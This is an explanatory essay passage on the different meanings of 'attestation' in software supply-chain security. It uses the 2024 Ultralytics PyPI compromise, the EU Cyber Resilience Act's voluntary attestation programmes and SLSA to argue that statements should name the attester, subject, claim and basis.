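Ultralytics makes a popular Python library for computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. It distributes the library through the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python packages. In December 2024 an attacker got four malicious versions of the library onto PyPI, according to *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024). These versions mined cryptocurrency on the computers of people who installed them.

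For versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, the attacker planted malicious code in a cache, a store of files that GitHub's build machines keep to save time. Ultralytics' own release workflow then built the code into the package, as TanStack's did in 2026. The first version stayed online for about 12 hours. About 36 hours after this first round, the attacker published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 using an API token (a kind of password for uploading packages) that Ultralytics had failed to cancel.

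Glenn Jocher, the company's chief executive, wrote in a security advisory that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff, an engineering director at Trail of Bits, which had helped build PyPI's attestations, disagreed. He replied that the release workflow had produced valid attestations and that PyPI had verified them. The attestations had even helped the investigation, because they gave a signed time and the exact version of the source code, which supported the theory that someone had poisoned the cache.

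Jocher didn't explain what provenance signing should have done, but "bypassed" suggests a barrier that keeps malicious code off PyPI. Woodruff treated it as a record of which workflow published a file, when, and from which version of the source. Such a record can be accurate even if the file contains malware, whereas a barrier that let the file through would have failed. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who traced the first round to the cache, took a similarly narrow view, saying that an attestation ties a file to a build job and a version of the source. A user can look up that version and read the workflow's instructions, but can't inspect the cache.

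Woodruff was right about the first round. "Bypassed" fits the second round better, because the attacker avoided the release workflow and those two versions had no attestations. But PyPI accepts packages without attestations, so there was no attestation check to bypass.

The wording also affects who is expected to fix the problem. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* says that the attack used no security flaw in PyPI. The faults were in Ultralytics' workflow, which had a type of weakness that security researchers had publicly documented since at least 2021, and in the token that Ultralytics had left active. Saying that the attacker defeated provenance signing would wrongly imply that PyPI had a flaw to repair.

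According to PyPI, the valid attestations showed investigators that the first two versions had come through the release workflow, so the malicious code was either in the source repository or added during the build. The last two versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which showed that the attacker had published them another way.

Ordinary users would have struggled to draw the same conclusion. According to Gooding, only about 9% of the most-downloaded packages on PyPI had attestations for their latest release at the time, so a package without one looked normal. PyPI expects installation software to help eventually, by recording which provenance a package should have and detecting when it is missing.

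### The EU's attestation programmes

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Companies that sell these products must check the components they take from others, including open-source ones. To make this easier, the Act's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) allows the European Commission to set up voluntary "security attestation programmes", in which an open-source project's developers, its users or other third parties could assess whether the project meets all or some of the Act's requirements. Article 25 therefore uses "attestation" for statements by people with very different interests in the result.

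Black's *Could Compliance Costs Sustain FOSS?* describes a proposal for these programmes to pay for open-source work. Manufacturers would provide steady funding and save on compliance costs, and the foundations behind the projects would not take on liability. Black presented the idea in February 2026 at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. In the lightest version, a maintainer would state on a form whether the project has functional tests, a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and a policy for ending support, which might take a few minutes.

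PyPI's attestations have almost nothing in common with such a form. Software produces them automatically when a developer publishes through a supported workflow, and they don't show whether the project has tests. A project could have a signed record for every release without ever completing the form, or complete the form without having any signed records.

*Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* uses "attestation" in both senses. Neag, a policy adviser at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), argues in it against "upstream attestations", meaning statements that open-source developers or their foundations would sign for manufacturers. Neag then recommends "public, verifiable attestations tied to artifacts", such as those made with Sigstore. The position is consistent because Neag objects to volunteers giving assurances about products they don't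 control, not to build systems publishing records of what they did. A policymaker who thought the word had one meaning could reasonably conclude that the article contradicts itself.

Supporters of the programmes disagree with Neag about the effect on volunteers. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) compares the repeated compliance requests that maintainers receive to a "denial-of-service attack" and argues that a standard attestation would spare maintainers these requests. It calls for several levels, so that small projects can choose what they can manage, with free basic attestations as the default. Another conference talk, FOSDEM's *Can security attestations deliver on their promise to simplify due diligence*, objects that the lightweight proposals offer manufacturers little of value. It describes the programme as an open-source counterpart to CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares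 that a product meets EU requirements. A form that took only a few minutes to complete would disappoint a manufacturer who expected something like a CE mark.

The European Commission has not yet decided what the programmes will require. In its open-source strategy of June 2026, it promised to "expedite the development" of the programmes and to create a voluntary EU assessment framework for open source. According to an annex, *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the Commission has hired outside help to develop the attestations.

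A week later, the Commission was still waiting for a final report from the firm Null Point Studio before taking the next steps, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026). Black founded the firm in 2025 (FOSDEM, *Æva Black*, 2026), so the report may favour some kind of form, although the Commission can choose something stricter. The public timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* runs to December 2027, when the Act applies in full, and lists other supplementary acts but none under Article 25.

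### Mistaken inferences

Ultralytics 8.3.41 had a valid signature, but nobody had inspected the package and found it safe. Anyone who read the signature as approval would have installed it. Khan called build attestations a big step forward but warned against trusting something "simply because something checks a box".

Reading a completed form as proof is also a mistake. A maintainer who ticks "yes" beside "functional tests" has stated that tests exist, but they may be failing or may not cover the part of the program that a manufacturer uses. The answer can also go out of date, and Neag expects most such statements to be stale by the time a manufacturer builds the component into a product. A provenance record is less likely to go out of date because it describes how one fixed file was made, which doesn't change.

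False statements can have legal consequences. OpenSSF's *Global Cyber Policy* mentions settlements with the US Department of Justice over inaccurate certifications of cybersecurity compliance. But a buyer still needs evidence that a signed form is accurate.

A missing attestation is just as easy to misread. When Ultralytics stopped producing attestations between one release and the next, the change was a sign of an attack. Under the voluntary scheme in the joint statement, a project may offer no higher-level attestation because it has no time for the paperwork, and the statement says explicitly that this does not imply non-compliance. A manufacturer that rejected every component without an "attestation" might catch the second Ultralytics attack, but could also reject well-run volunteer projects.

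"Attested" is vaguest when the writer doesn't say who attested to what. Suppose a manufacturer asks its suppliers in a questionnaire whether every component is attested. A supplier who used Ultralytics 8.3.41 could honestly have answered yes.

SLSA warns readers not to confuse its software attestations with remote attestation, but the warning doesn't mention human vouching, the other likely confusion. A software attestation can contain a person's review, so even readers who heed the warning have to read the predicate to find out whether a person or a machine made the claim.

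### The case for one word

Eddie Knight, in an article for OpenSSF (2026), argues that "attestation" has a clear meaning but many uses. It is "a claim about something by someone". Knight contrasts it with "policy", which can mean either a security tool's settings or the rules an organisation sets for itself. In Knight's example, telling someone you are married, showing them the marriage certificate, and letting them look it up in a database are all attestations, each with more evidence than the last. How much evidence the listener needs depends on how much the answer matters.

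This definition fits a quote, a provenance record and a pharmacist's approval. In every case, someone issues a statement about a subject, and a relying party decides whether to accept it. Unmitigated Risk similarly describes an attestation as an input to a decision, not the decision itself. The common structure also helps programmers, because the same software can store and find SLSA attestations about builds, tests and reviews without interpreting their claims.

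However, the marriage example involves one claim with better and better evidence, while a quote and a pharmacist's approval support different claims. Looking up the certificate makes it more likely that Knight is married, but a more secure processor doesn't make it more likely that 5 mg is the right dose.

People who defend a general meaning of "attestation" also disagree about what it covers. Knight counts even a spoken remark. Unmitigated Risk reserves the word for signed statements from a system that protects its signing key, and calls a vendor's promise only a claim. By that standard, a maintainer's form under the Cyber Resilience Act would not be an attestation.

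Knight advises asking what an attestation is in the particular circumstance. That is a good question for a relying party, and the person making the statement can save everyone time by answering it in advance.

### Naming the attester, subject, claim and basis

A clear statement names the attester (who or what makes it), the subject (exactly what it is about), the claim (what the attester asserts about the subject) and the basis (how the attester knows). The table applies this to three sentences. The second sentence assumes that a maintainer has filled in the light form proposed for the Cyber Resilience Act.

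| Sentence | Attester | Subject | Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Ultralytics 8.3.41 has valid attestations." | Ultralytics' release workflow on GitHub | The package file with a particular hash | The workflow published this file from a particular version of the source | The identity that GitHub gave the workflow while it ran |
| "This library has a security attestation." | The library's maintainer | The project on the date of the form | It has tests, a contact for vulnerability reports and a policy for ending support | The maintainer's own knowledge |
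| "The model was trained on attested data." | Not stated | Some data, not identified | Not stated | Not stated |

A reader could not mistake the full version of the Ultralytics sentence for a safety check, but might still assume that the package contained only what was in the source. The basis gives a reason to doubt this, since GitHub's identity service can confirm which workflow ran but not what was in its cache. When a wrong assumption is this likely, the attester should also state what it did not check.

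In the library's case, the fuller wording lets a manufacturer see that it is relying on one person's description of the project and decide whether to look at the tests itself.

The sentence about the model can't be completed without more information, because it could mean any of these:

- An Intel processor signed measurements showing that the training program read the file with hash D.
- The supplier's build server signed a record that it exported file D from a particular table of doses.
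- A pharmacist signed a statement that she had compared all 10,000 answers in file D with the 2026 formulary and that they agreed.

If file D contains the 300 wrong doses, the processor's and the server's statements can still be true, but the pharmacist's is false. A hospital that received only the original sentence would have to ask the developer which of the three statements it meant.

SLSA's general model has places for the attester, the subject and the claim. It has no required field for the basis, so whoever designs a new kind of predicate should add one. A manufacturer with hundreds of components could record all four in spreadsheet columns instead of full sentences. An attester could still lie, but the lie would be specific enough for someone to check.

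### Machine or person, origin or content

Most of the attestations that machines produce are about origin or process, and people often ask experts to vouch for content. It is tempting to conclude that machines attest to origin and people to correctness. But who attests and what they attest to are separate questions, as these examples show:

| Attester | Origin and process | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
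| Machine | A processor signs a quote showing which program trained the model on which file | A program in a TEE checks 10,000 formal proofs with Lean's kernel, and the quote reports that all of them passed |
| Person | A maintainer states that a project has tests and a contact for reporting vulnerabilities | A pharmacist states that the 300 corrected doses agree with the formulary |

A hospital that asks for a "human attestation" of the drug-dose file could receive a sales manager's signed statement that the answers came from a reputable source. If the hospital needs to know whether the doses match a formulary, it should ask for a person or a program to check them against one.

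The table does not rank attestations by reliability. Loki, the error-prone fact-checking program, belongs in the same cell as Lean's kernel, and a pharmacist who checks every dose against the formulary belongs in the same cell as one who approves 300 answers without reading them.

An attested audit of the drug-dose model would belong partly in both rows, because a machine counts the matching answers but a person decides which answers are right.
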